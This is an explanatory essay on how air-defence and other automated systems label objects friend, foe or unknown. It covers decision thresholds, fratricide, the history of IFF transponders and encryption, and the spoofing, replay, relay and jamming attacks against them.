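# How automated defences label things friend, foe or unknown, and how those labels can be manipulated

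## How a system decides between friend, foe and unknown

In the military, identification means working out whether a detected object belongs to one's own side, an enemy or a bystander. Air-defence crews have done this with aircraft since the First World War. Software now does much the same job elsewhere. Spam filters sort mail, antivirus programs sort files, and safety filters sort the requests that people type into AI chatbots. Each of these systems is a three-way classifier, meaning it labels every object friendly, hostile or unknown. The label then shapes what happens next. Air defences may let an aircraft fly on or fire a missile at it, and a spam filter may send a message to the inbox, the junk folder or quarantine, where it stays until somebody looks at it.

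Such a system can mistakenly label a hostile object friendly, which makes a false friend, or label a friendly or neutral object hostile, which makes a false foe. In war, a false foe may lead to fratricide, the killing of soldiers by their own side. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Persian Gulf War, or 24 percent, to fratricide. *Avoiding Fratricide*, the study's chapter on general considerations, cautions that the share looked so high partly because few Americans died at all, and partly because counts from earlier wars had missed some such deaths.

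### Why there are three labels

A system with only two labels must call every doubtful object a friend or a foe. The more evidence its designers require before it labels an object hostile, the fewer friends come under fire and the more foes get through. Better sensors reduce both errors, but with a given set of sensors, reducing one increases the other.

A system labels an object "unknown" (or "undecided") when the evidence does not support either "friend" or "foe" strongly enough. The label describes the state of the evidence, since the object itself is one or the other all along. Using it allows time for more evidence, which often comes when the aircraft turns away, comes within sight or answers a second radio call.

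Evidence can fall short for two reasons. Computer scientists call the third label, unknown, a reject option, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In an ambiguous case, the object resembles both classes, like an aircraft that gives the right password while diving at a ship. In a novel case, it resembles nothing the system has on file, like an aircraft of a type missing from its catalogue. Another independent reading may well settle an ambiguous case, but it will do little for a novel one until somebody extends the catalogue.

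### The label and the action

A label is a judgement about what an object is, and deciding what to do about the object is a separate step. An air-defence system keeps a running record, called a track, of each object it detects, with a number, a history of positions and a label. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) divides authority over a track into the right to assign the label (identification authority), the right to prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept (commit authority), and the right to permit the attack itself (engagement authority). Even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the decision to engage remains separate from the decision to commit.

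A hostile label does not always lead to an attack. For example, a missile crew may be certain that an aircraft is hostile but also certain that it is out of range. A system may also attack an object it has not labelled hostile, because every system needs a default action for objects that stay unknown: let them pass, hold them or attack them.

*Avoiding Fratricide* describes two opposite defaults within one country's forces, so that two groups may respond in opposite ways to identical radar pictures. During hostilities, the defenders of a US Navy aircraft carrier assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly, or at least harmless, because the carrier is enormously valuable and a single attacker that gets through can put it out of action for a long time. Fighter pilots who defend a wide area treat an unknown aircraft as a possible friend until they have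 positive evidence against it. An intruder that slips past them still has to face belts of missiles, more fighters and finally the local guns, while a friendly aircraft shot down by mistake is lost for good.

Commanders can also change the default from day to day by setting what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a weapons control status, which can be free, tight or hold. Under "free" a crew may fire at anything it has not recognised as friendly. Under "tight" it may fire only at what it has recognised as hostile, and under "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The Army's Patriot missile batteries spent the 1991 war on permanent hold against aircraft. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, the next chapter of the congressional study, reports that under this rule friendly aircraft strayed into Army defence zones many times and no ground unit shot one down, but Patriot also contributed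 essentially nothing to defence against aircraft.

### When to attack, when to clear and when to wait

Suppose the system has reduced its evidence to one number, p, the probability that the object is hostile. It can attack the object, clear it (let it pass as a friend) or wait. Let F be the cost of attacking a friend, H the cost of clearing a foe and d the cost of waiting, all in the same arbitrary units, and let correct actions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

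- attack: (1 − p)F, since the object is a friend with probability 1 − p
- clear: pH
- wait: d, whatever the object is

Attacking has a lower expected loss than waiting when (1 − p)F < d, which rearranges to p > 1 − d/F. Clearing has a lower expected loss than waiting when pH < d, or p < d/H. The system should wait when p is between those two thresholds. This range is the undecided band, which gives rise to the label "unknown".

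If F = 200 and H = 100, shooting a friend is twice as bad as missing a foe. With a low penalty for waiting, d = 5, the system attacks above 1 − 5/200 = 0.975, clears below 5/100 = 0.05, and waits in between. If the penalty rises to d = 50, perhaps because the object is a minute away instead of ten, the thresholds move to 0.75 and 0.5. The system now attacks an object at p = 0.8 and clears one at p = 0.3, although the evidence about them is unchanged and it would have waited on both before.

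| Cost of waiting, d | Clear below | Attack above | Undecided band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.05 to 0.975 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 66.7 | 0.667 | 0.667 | none |
| 80 | 0.667 | 0.667 | none |

The band closes where the two thresholds meet, at d = FH/(F + H), which is about 66.7 here. Above that value of d, waiting never has the lowest expected loss, so the system attacks if p is above F/(F + H), or two thirds, and otherwise clears the object. Time pressure alone can therefore turn a three-way classifier into a two-way one with no "unknown" label, even if the sensors are just as good and the object is just as ambiguous.

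The idea comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognise patterns. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rule for rejection and the general relation between how often a machine errs and how often it declines to answer. In the cost-based form that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits to the 1970 paper, the machine abstains whenever the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. The textbook version treats both errors as equally bad. With F = H = 1 and a waiting cost of c, the thresholds become 1 − c and c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes them for two classes. The same paper notes that the rule does not require an exact p. With c = 0.2, anything above 0.8 counts as a positive, so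 the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

Soldiers do not work through these inequalities, but *Avoiding Fratricide* reports a similar pattern in their behaviour. A Defense Department chart in the chapter plots a shooter's confidence that the target is an enemy against his sense of danger. Where he feels safe, he fires only when almost certain. Where he feels in immediate grave danger, he may fire unless he is highly confident that the target is *not* an enemy. The chart is a sketch without measurements, but training exercises provide some. In air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons make identification errors most often, because a gun crew cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead. In tank exercises, attacks on friends become rarer as the range shortens, because targets are easier to recognise, but become common again at very close quarters.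 These results fit the rule, but they are equally consistent with ordinary confusion and fear, and the chapter itself attributes the close-range accidents to the stress of a melee.

Waiting too long to fire also causes losses. *Avoiding Fratricide* draws total losses as a curve that falls at first, as stricter precautions save friends, and then rises as the precautions give the enemy time to shoot. The National Academies' *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) makes the same point and attributes the rise in losses to slow reaction. After the Gulf War, press reports alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Defense Department was unsure but thought a missile from the ground was more likely to have destroyed the jet.

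The fixed d is the weakest part of the model. It has to represent everything that waiting might lead to, including the chance that the later decision is also wrong. It also stays the same for a bomber and an airliner, even though waiting ten seconds is more dangerous with a bomber.

### What silence is worth

The system must estimate p from evidence, which can be cooperative or non-cooperative. Cooperative identification relies on the object to answer a challenge or carry a credential. The standard military case is IFF (identification friend or foe), in which an interrogator sends a radio challenge and a friendly transponder returns the expected reply. A painted insignia is cooperative too. Non-cooperative identification uses what an observer can detect without the object's help, such as its shape, speed, engine characteristics or radar emissions.

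A correct reply to a cooperative system is good evidence of a friend, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of a foe, since the object may be a neutral or a friend with a broken transponder. *Avoiding Fratricide* concludes that cooperative systems identify only friends, and that only non-cooperative ones can positively identify an enemy. The carrier's defenders, who presume an unknown object is hostile, therefore want a reliable question-and-answer system, while the area defenders, who presume it is friendly, need a system that recognises foes. Non-cooperative evidence can be ambiguous when both sides use the same equipment. In 1991 Syria, an ally, used the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French aircraft as France.

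A third source of evidence, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call procedural identification, falls somewhere between these two. Controllers assume an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the prescribed routes, heights and times, and may assume it is hostile when it does not. This method costs almost nothing, but any pilot who learns the routes can pass as friendly.

How much weight a system should give to a missing reply depends on the mix of friends and foes in the sky. If there are 98 friends and 2 foes, and 5 percent of the friends fail to reply to the challenge while 0.1 percent of the foes forge a reply, the silent group contains, on average, 4.9 friends and 1.998 foes. The probability that a silent object is hostile is then 1.998/6.898, or about 0.29, even though almost every foe is silent.

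If 20 percent of the friends fail to reply, the silent group includes 19.6 friends, and the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile falls to about 0.09. A failure rate that high need not mean bad equipment. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had switched off their transponders on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a challenge would give them away. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* concludes that in wars where one side controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably a friend, so silence will probably not justify firing.

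Let F = 200 be the harm of firing on a friend, H = 100 the harm of sparing a foe, and d = 5 the harm of waiting. A silent object has a 0.29 probability of being hostile if 5 percent of friendly transponders are off, and 0.09 if 20 percent are. Both values fall in the undecided band, so the system waits. With d = 50, it clears the object in both cases. Now suppose the defenders are protecting a carrier, which raises H to 1,000, and have no time left to wait. The single threshold for firing, F/(F + H), drops to one sixth, so they fire at 0.29 and hold fire at 0.09. Their decision then depends on how many friendly transponders are off, which they may not know. If they believe 5 percent are off when the true figure is 20, they will fire on silent objects of which about nine in ten are friends.

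### Five grades and four sensors

Real systems combine several sensors, and some use more than three labels. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, took a five-step scale from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. The three middle labels divide "unknown" according to which way the evidence leans. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an attack, so the extra labels add detail about a contact's likely identity but don't change the main division between shooting and not shooting.

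Ralston's method rests on the likelihood ratio of a reading: how probable the reading is if the object is hostile, divided by how probable it is if the object is friendly. A ratio above 1 points towards a foe. His example has four sensors with invented performance figures, which give these ratios:

| Sensor | Friendly reading | No verdict | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio challenge | 0.17 | 2.25 (no reply) | none possible |
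| Non-cooperative recognition | 0.25 | 1.09 | 6 |
| Visual observation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Shared track network | 0.07 | 3.00 | 4 |

If the sensors err independently, the ratios multiply. An object that stays silent and looks hostile on the other three sensors scores 2.25 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 270. Multiplying this score by the odds that the object was a foe before the readings gives the odds after them. With nine friends for every foe, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are 30 to 1, or p of about 0.97.

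The four sensors can produce 54 combinations of readings, and a rule of engagement must classify each as hostile or not. That makes about 10^16 possible rules. Almost all of them are bad, and Ralston finds the good ones by ranking the combinations from the highest ratio to the lowest. The most cautious rule labels nothing hostile. The next labels only the top combination hostile, the one after that the top two, and so on until everything is labelled hostile. No other rule can identify more foes without also labelling more friends hostile.

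The threshold between "hostile" and "unknown-assume enemy" is where the odds of hostility equal the extra harm that the stronger label does to a friend divided by the extra harm that the weaker label allows from a foe. This generalises the earlier rule, because the harm from a middle grade may now differ between friends and foes. With F = 200 and a harm of 5 from waiting in both cases, the odds are 195/5, or 39 to 1, which again gives p = 0.975. The ranking depends only on the sensors, and the thresholds depend only on harms and base rates, so a commander can revise the thresholds when the war changes without altering the ranking.

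With nine friends to one foe and Ralston's illustrative costs, "hostile" begins at a p of about 0.90, "unknown-assume enemy" at 0.41, "unknown evaluated" at 0.17 and "unknown-assume friend" at 0.09. Suppose an object doesn't reply to the challenge, recognition returns nothing, nothing is visible and the network has no entry for it. Together, these missing signals multiply the odds that it is a foe by about 7.4, because under these figures a friend would probably have left a trace somewhere. That makes p about 0.45, so the object is labelled "unknown-assume enemy" rather than the neutral "unknown evaluated".

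The system as a whole is cautious. It labels about 88 percent of friends "friend" and only 0.06 percent "hostile". It labels only 13 percent of foes "hostile", 65 percent "unknown-assume enemy" and 9 percent "friend". When Ralston raises the share of friends to 99 percent, as might happen after some days of a successful air campaign, even the full score of 270 gives a p of only about 0.73, so no combination of readings reaches the "hostile" threshold. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then never to engage, much like Patriot's permanent hold in 1991.

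Extra sensors help, even mediocre ones. If the system is set to catch half of all foes, adding three sensors to the original four cuts the share of friends it declares hostile from about 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. If the sensors are poor and a commander caps both error rates at 1 percent, the system stays within the caps by leaving a large fraction of objects undeclared.

This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but Ralston notes that reports from the shared network may not be. The network carries other units' conclusions, some of which may rest on an earlier radio challenge to the same aircraft. A single reply would then be counted twice in the product. This can happen without any deception, but a deceiver would benefit from it.

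### Four ways to manipulate a label

Each of the outcomes below can come about by accident. Each can also be somebody's aim.

- *False friend*: a hostile object obtains a friendly label. Invented example: a smuggler's boat transmits a fishing vessel's registration number, and the coastguard lets it by.
- *False foe*: a friendly or neutral object obtains a hostile label. Invented example: a rival plants a stolen tag in an honest shopper's bag, and the door alarm sounds.
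- *Forced unknown*: somebody deliberately pushes an object into the undecided class, to delay a decision or to overload reviewers. Invented example: a crowd of visitors with smudged passes fills the guard's inspection queue.
- *Label reset*: an event deletes or replaces a label, or the evidence behind it, so that the system judges the object afresh. Invented example: a banned visitor walks behind a pillar, and the camera software opens a clean record for him.

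Under the rule, a foe is mislabelled as a friend when p is below d/H, and a friend is mislabelled as a foe when p is above 1 − d/F. How hard it is to pass a foe off as a friend depends on what is at stake. In the example of 98 friends and 2 foes, the starting probability that an object is a foe is 0.02, already below the clearing threshold of 0.05, so a forged reply gets an object through even if the defenders know that every foe can forge one. For the carrier, with H = 1,000 and time to wait, the clearing threshold is 0.005, and a reply is no longer enough to clear an object once about 23 percent of foes can forge one.

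The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that formation assessment, in which controllers extend one aircraft's label to others flying in support of it, can also cause both errors. Controllers may label a foe friendly because it is close to a friend, or label a friend hostile because it is chasing a foe. Some ships and missile batteries can label aircraft automatically, with no person involved, which saves time in a crowded sky but carries the same risks.

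A label can reset without any forgery. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes a case from airborne radar. Operators sometimes track an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, which is about the best evidence they can get that it is hostile. Then it flies behind a mountain and the radar loses the track. When an echo appears on the far side, nobody can tell where that aircraft took off, and p falls back towards the base rate. The new label depends on the defenders' threshold. At 0.02, the area defenders in the worked example would clear the object, while the carrier's defenders would hold it as unknown.

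Chow's rule gives no protection here because it takes p as given. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The errors in that work come from imperfect estimation. Errors caused by an opponent are worse in one respect, because he chooses them and will prefer those that move an object across a threshold.

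A forced unknown delays decisions about other objects, even though it looks like the mildest of the four because the system has neither attacked a friend nor cleared a foe. Each undecided object takes up somebody's attention and makes the others in the queue wait longer, which raises d for all of them. If d rises above 66.7 in the first example, the undecided band disappears, and the operators have to clear or attack everything in it on the evidence they already have.

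## Radio challenge and reply between radar and aircraft

On the morning of 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, Royal Air Force (RAF) Spitfires shot down two RAF Hurricanes over eastern England, killing one of the pilots. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) reconstructs the episode from squadron records and court-martial papers. At about 6.15 a searchlight crew had heard an unidentified aircraft above thick fog, and headquarters sent up twelve Hurricanes to investigate. The wartime head of Fighter Command confirmed in 1954 that the unidentified aircraft had been a Dutch civilian plane.

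The radar station at Canewdon monitored the sea, but its pulses also went out over the land behind it. An electronic block that was supposed to suppress echoes from that side had failed, so Hurricanes climbing inland appeared on the screen as raiders approaching from the east. Controllers sent up more fighters, which appeared as more raiders, until 116 aircraft were in the air. By the time the Spitfire pilots met the Hurricanes, they expected to find Germans.

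The RAF had one aid to identification, a clockwork device called pip-squeak. For 14 seconds in every minute, it took over a fighter's radio to send a signal from which ground stations worked out the fighter's position, and the pilot could not talk during that time. Adolf Malan, who led the Spitfires, said he had called off the attack, but the two pilots who fired never heard him, and Black suggests that pip-squeak cut him off. This is possible, but nobody has shown that Malan's aircraft carried the device that day, and a brief order given at a random moment has only about a one in four chance of overlapping with the signal.

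Engineers had been developing IFF alongside the radar, but it was badly behind schedule and most RAF aircraft still lacked it. Radar operators therefore could not tell whether an aircraft that sent no reply was a friend or a raider.

### Replies that anyone could trigger or copy

Engineers first tried to identify friendly craft on radar by making their echoes look different. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes a 1937 British trial in which a switch opened and closed in the middle of a wire running the length of an aircraft, making the echo grow and shrink in a regular pattern. This worked for one aircraft, but several together would have produced a jumble. In 1939 the US Navy got a similar effect by putting rotating rods on top of a destroyer, but an enemy could easily have copied them.

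The next idea was the transponder, a radio that detects a radar pulse and sends one back. Britain tested a Mark I in 1939 and began fitting the Mark II to aircraft in 1940. According to the RAF Museum's *Battle of Britain* (2025), the Mark II gave the operators of Chain Home, the coastal radar network, a distinctive signal that separated friendly aircraft from enemy ones. But only a few aircraft carried it during the battle. It also had to receive signals on the frequency of every friendly radar it might encounter, and new radars kept appearing.

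Vivian Bowden, the engineer in charge of the Mark III, recalled hearing about a Stirling bomber that got lost on its way home from a raid on the Ruhr. Controllers took it for an enemy and sent two Beaufighters after it. One shot down the Stirling, and then the other shot down the first Beaufighter.

The Mark III moved identification to a radio band separate from any radar's and used a separate ground transmitter, the interrogator, to send the challenge. One transponder could now work with every radar that had an interrogator beside it, and the Mark III became the standard set of the Western Allies. However, any transmitter on the right band could trigger it, and anyone who had a set could give the friendly reply. The Soviet Union, which soon became the West's main opponent, received 500 sets during the war.

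To keep the sets out of enemy hands, engineers fitted many of them with a small explosive charge, which the crew was meant to set off with a switch before baling out. Pilots often pressed the switch by mistake and destroyed their means of identification in flight.

Crews using Germany's wartime transponder, the Erstling, dialled in a new code each day so that ground operators could check whether an aircraft's reply was the right one. But the transponder could not verify that a challenge came from a German radar. The British built a transmitter called Perfectos that imitated the challenge, fitted it to Mosquito fighters and homed in on the replies. When German crews realised this, they switched their transponders off, and their own side shot at them more often. British bombers could leave their transponders off over Germany and switch them on again near home, but German night fighters were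 over their own territory almost all the time, so they needed to identify themselves for nearly the whole flight.

After the war, the Mark X moved the challenge and the reply to separate frequencies. A later addition let each aircraft send its own number, one of 4,096. Civil aviation could use the same system from 1953, and a collision between two airliners over New York in 1960 sped up its adoption. Like a car's registration plate, the number tells a controller which aircraft is which, but anyone can dial one in.

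The Mark X still answered any interrogator, and both sides in the Vietnam War exploited transponders with that weakness. North Vietnam tracked American aircraft by their replies. American fighters carried a device, code-named Combat Tree, that read the Soviet-type transponders of North Vietnamese aircraft. These replies were unusually valuable because they positively identified a foe, while a cooperative system normally identifies only friends. Like the Germans before them, North Vietnamese pilots could leave their transponders on and reveal themselves to American fighters, or turn them off and look like intruders to their own missile crews.

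### One exchange under a secret key

American engineers began work on an encrypted challenge in 1954. It became Mode 4 of the Mark XII system, which started to replace the Mark X in US service in the early 1970s. Interrogator and transponder now share a secret number, the key, and each uses it to check the other. In outline, an exchange goes like this:

1. The radar detects an object, and the interrogator sends a challenge in the same direction as the radar beam.
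2. The challenge contains a proof, which the interrogator has calculated from the key.
3. The transponder does the same calculation. If the results differ, it ignores the challenge.
4. If they match, it calculates a reply and transmits it in all directions.
5. The interrogator compares the reply with the one it expected. Since it knows where the beam was pointing, the system can attach the result to a track.

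An invented example shows how the key and the time enter the calculation. Suppose both sides hold the key 37 and it is minute 14. The interrogator picks the number 58, multiplies it by the key and adds the minute, which gives 58 × 37 + 14 = 2,160. The last two digits, 60, are the proof. The interrogator sends 58 and 60. The transponder does the same calculation on 58, also gets 60 and accepts the challenge. It then repeats the calculation on the proof, which gives 60 × 37 + 14 = 2,234, and replies with the last two digits, 34. The interrogator has also worked out 34, so it labels the object a friend.

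Suppose an enemy records this exchange. If he replays the challenge at minute 15, the transponder calculates 61 instead of 60 and does not reply. If he flies towards the radar, the interrogator sends a new number, say 71, for which the correct reply is 31, so the recorded 34 fails. Anyone could work out this toy key from one or two exchanges, but a real cipher has to withstand an opponent who has recorded a great many. Using the minute in the calculation is closer to how Mode 5 works than to its predecessor, Mode 4, which changed its code only once a day.

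An enemy can also guess the reply. Suppose there are 20 possible replies, 95 percent of friends have a working transponder, and the object is as likely to be a foe as a friend. A foe's guess succeeds one time in 20, so after one correct reply the probability that the object is hostile is 0.05. That is too high for the defenders of the aircraft carrier in the first section, who would clear an object only below 0.005. If they challenge again and get another correct reply, the probability falls to about 0.003, because a guesser gets both right only once in 400 attempts. Repeating the challenge is therefore an easy defence against guessing, but it does not stop an enemy who has the key or can get the right answer from elsewhere.

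A correct reply proves that a transponder with the current key answered from roughly the right direction. To label the aircraft on their radar a friend, the defenders must also assume that it is carrying that transponder and that its crew is still on their side.

### Why silence proves nothing

*Avoiding Fratricide* does not treat silence as positive evidence of an enemy. A hostile aircraft has one obvious reason to be silent, but a friendly aircraft may have any of several:

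- Its transponder is broken, as a British Tornado's was when an American Patriot battery shot it down in 2003, or the pilot has switched it off.
- It has the wrong key, or belongs to an ally with incompatible equipment.
- Somebody is jamming the signals.
- So many radars are challenging it, sometimes hundreds of times a second in busy airspace, that the transponder cannot keep up.
- Another aircraft nearby replies at the same moment and the two signals garble each other.
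- Its own body blocks the signal, which is why an aircraft with Mode 5 needs one antenna on top and another underneath.

Neutral aircraft may have no military transponder. In all of these cases the interrogator receives no usable reply, and the missing reply doesn't show which case caused it. IFF alone therefore sorts objects only into friends and unknowns. As the first section's arithmetic showed, how strongly a missing reply suggests a foe depends on how many friends also fail to reply.

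*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that if every airliner announces itself, people will assume that a silent aircraft is military. This protects airliners but does not show whose air force the silent aircraft belongs to. The armed forces disliked Mode S, a newer civil system that gives each aircraft a permanent number, because somebody who recorded the numbers for long enough could learn, for example, how often a particular aircraft returned to its depot for maintenance. One proposed solution was to give the military a block of numbers to shuffle among its aircraft.

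The same chapter suggests using IFF as a first filter. Non-cooperative sensors, which can identify a foe, are expensive and may be scarce, so a force can reserve them for aircraft that have not replied. The chapter illustrates the benefit with two systems that each misclassify 10 percent of friends as hostile. If their errors are independent and the force fires only when both systems classify an aircraft as hostile, it fires on 1 percent of friends.

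The chapter warns in a footnote that the errors may not be independent, because battle damage can change how an aircraft appears to the sensors and also disable its transponder. Damaged aircraft are therefore the friends most at risk. If half of each system's errors come from damage that defeats both, 5 percent of friends fail both tests for that reason alone. Chance failures among the rest bring the total to about 5.3 percent, more than five times the advertised figure.

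### What encryption stops, and what it leaves open

*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes three ways an enemy can defeat an IFF system: exploiting it to get information, spoofing it to appear to be a friend, or denying its use to the other side. Encryption defends well against most spoofing and some exploitation, but it does little to prevent denial.

| Attack | Result if it works | Does encryption stop it? |
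|---|---|---|
| Copying a fixed reply | False friend | Yes, if the reply depends on a secret key |
| Guessing a reply | False friend | Mostly, if there are many possible replies |
| Replaying an old reply | False friend | Yes, if each challenge is new |
| Inventing a challenge | Friendly aircraft reveals itself | Mostly, if there are enough possible challenges |
| Replaying a real challenge | Friendly aircraft reveals itself | Only once the code has changed |
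| Listening for replies to real challenges | Friendly aircraft reveals itself | No |
| Relaying a challenge to a real friend | False friend | No |
| Jamming | Friends become unknown | No |

In a replay attack, an enemy records a challenge and sends it again. In the late 1960s the US Navy flight-tested a system called TACIT, which changed its codes automatically and so quickly that a recorded challenge became useless before an enemy could resend it. Users of the Mark XII changed codes by hand, and a recorded challenge remained good until they did. The chapter also describes guessing as a realistic threat to the Mark XII, because modern electronics could try scores of the thousands of possible challenges every second.

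Encryption only partly solves the problem of hostile interrogation. The transponder ignores a false challenge, but it answers a true one in all directions, and an enemy who cannot read the answer may still detect the transmission. The pilots who switched off their sets over Vietnam feared friendly challenges as well as enemy ones, and others told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done the same more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. The chapter counts the on/off switch as another means of denial, and perhaps the most important one. An enemy who makes pilots afraid to answer has pushed friendly aircraft into the unknown class without breaking the cipher or jamming the signal, and their own side must then work out who they are.

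In a relay attack, the intruder passes the challenge to a real friend, gets the correct reply and sends it back as his own. The computer scientist Ross Anderson made the attack famous as the "MIG-in-the-middle" in his textbook *Security Engineering*. In his story, set during South Africa's war in Angola, Cuban MiGs waited until South African bombers were attacking a target there, then flew towards the South African air defences. When the defences challenged them, the MiGs passed the challenge to ground stations in Angola, which transmitted it to the bombers. The bombers' transponders replied correctly, the stations relayed the reply to the MiGs, and the defenders let the MiGs through.

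It is disputed whether any of this happened, so the story is poor evidence about the war, but it is still good evidence of a gap in the design. Encryption guarantees only that the reply came from somebody with the key, which is true in a relay attack. A longer key wouldn't prevent the attack, and neither would changing the codes more often, as long as the relay is faster than the changes. Repeating the challenge doesn't help either, because the real friend answers correctly every time.

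Measuring distance is a better defence. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay before a reply shows how far away the transponder is. If a MiG is 50 kilometres from the radar and the relay route from the MiG to the bomber is 80 kilometres long, a direct reply from the MiG would involve a round trip of 100 kilometres, but a relayed one would involve 260. The relayed reply would arrive at least 530 microseconds late and seem to come from an aircraft 130 kilometres away, while the radar echo would show one at 50. An interrogator would detect the trick if it compared the two distances, but not if it only checked the code. If the South African equipment displayed replies by distance, the operators in Anderson's story must have overlooked a large discrepancy.

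An enemy can jam the signals without knowing the code, and military users of the Mark XII considered the system easy to jam. The planned Mark XV would have resisted jamming better, changed codes about once a second, and kept each reply no stronger than the distance required. The Defense Department cancelled it in December 1990 because it was becoming too complex and too expensive. The forces needed at least 17,000 sets, and at the estimated price some vehicles would have gone without. That would have defeated much of the purpose, because a cooperative system becomes useful only when nearly everybody on one's own side has it.

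### When the key changes

Users have to change the key regularly, because the longer it stays in use, the more chances an enemy has to steal it or work it out. After each change, earlier correct replies no longer count, and every friend has to prove itself again with the new key.

An aircraft that has missed the key change does not reply at all. In the toy example, a transponder with an old key of 36 would calculate 58 × 36 + 14 = 2,102, which gives a proof of 02. The proof it received was 60, so it rejects the challenge as false. The check that protects the aircraft from hostile interrogation now stops it from answering its own side. The crew may not know that anything is wrong, and to the radar operator the aircraft looks the same as one without a transponder.

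If a missile battery's interrogator has the old key, every friendly aircraft looks unknown to the battery, whereas an old key in one aircraft affects only that aircraft. A missing reply then doesn't help the battery's crew tell friend from foe, but they may still treat it as suspicious. The lack of any replies is a clue that the battery's key is wrong, although this is less obvious if only a few aircraft fly past.

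An enemy that captures a key may be able to pass as a friend until the key's owners change it. But if they change it immediately, every aircraft that has not yet received the new key becomes unknown. Suppose the new key reaches 80 of 100 friendly aircraft on the first day. The other 20 are silent. The same fraction of friendly aircraft was silent in the first section's example, where about nine in ten silent aircraft were friends.

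In the Mark XII era, somebody had to carry printed keys securely to every unit, and crews set them mechanically. Some US Army air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys interfered with their training. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that the keys were classified only as "confidential" and suggests that part of the problem was motivation. It describes a system then in development that would transmit partial keys openly by radio and have a local computer turn them into working ones. Nobody would have to carry a printed key or even know what the key was, so there would be less for a spy to steal.

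Changing codes automatically saves crews work, but it makes the system depend on clocks. The Mark XV design would have used a "seed" key to generate one code after another, and thousands of sets around the world would have had to switch codes at the same moment. An aircraft whose clock was too far off would have failed to reply, just as if it had the wrong key.

*Avoiding Fratricide* considers temporary allies, such as Syria in 1991, that need working IFF to avoid being shot at but may later become opponents. Changing the keys turns their aircraft back into unknowns, which was not possible with the Mark III sets that went to the Soviet Union. However, a former ally still has the equipment and can load it with its own keys for use against its old partners. The study mentions giving such allies a simpler, compatible version as one solution. Another is to give each ally a separate area to defend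 and take special care along the borders, which avoids sharing the technology.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

In 1995 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a replacement for Mode 4, and in 2002 NATO ratified the standard that made the replacement, Mode 5, mandatory for its members. According to the trade magazine European Security & Defence, Mode 5 encrypts both challenges and replies, works at longer range than Mode 4 and is better at separating aircraft that fly close together. Its codes depend on the time of day and change every few seconds, so a recording is useful only very briefly. A reply can also include the aircraft's identity and its position from satellite navigation.

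The position in a Mode 5 reply should help against relays. In Anderson's story, the reply would have given the bomber's position rather than the MiG's, and comparing it with the radar track would have revealed the mismatch. But this check also makes a friendly label depend on satellite navigation, and a friendly aircraft whose receiver gives a false position could fail it.

Mode 5 does not work with Mode 4, so every aircraft, ship and missile battery needs new equipment. A mix of equipment can cause serious confusion. During one month around the Allied landings at Salerno in 1943, the British cruiser *Delhi* met aircraft with five different versions of IFF, and many friendly aircraft that showed no IFF at all. An aircraft with only Mode 4 cannot answer an interrogator with only Mode 5. To avoid this, American policy in 2018 allowed a period of mixed operation, and the forces kept Mode 4 longer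 than planned. A joint trial off the US East Coast, reported in 2014, found both successes and deficiencies in the new equipment.

Mode 4 lost its NATO certification on 30 June 2020, which left Mode 5 as the alliance's only standard military IFF, but not everybody had it. NATO had upgraded its own radar aircraft, while each member country was responsible for its own forces. The alliance told European Security & Defence that it would be premature to predict when the change would be complete. Some countries outside NATO, including India and South Africa, were still using Mode 4, and the US Air Force continued to support it for them. In a joint operation with such a partner, certification matters less than whether the specific aircraft and battery share a mode and a key.

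### Small drones

Small drones make the problem of cost worse. *Avoiding Fratricide* raises the question of whether an identification system can cover everything on the battlefield or only what can carry a large, expensive transponder. At the Mark XV's estimated price, even some crewed aircraft and ships would have gone without one. A transponder that is affordable on a fighter may cost more than a small drone and weigh more than it can lift. If most friendly drones have no transponder, a failure to reply is as weak a sign of an enemy as it was over Essex in 1939.

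Even a cheap, light transponder would leave problems. Forces expect to lose small drones, and each one that comes down behind enemy lines might give the enemy a key. Keys that last only hours would limit the damage, but somebody would have to load new ones into every drone just as often. Many drones answering at once could also overload the radio channel, as airliners did before Mode S let controllers address one aircraft at a time.

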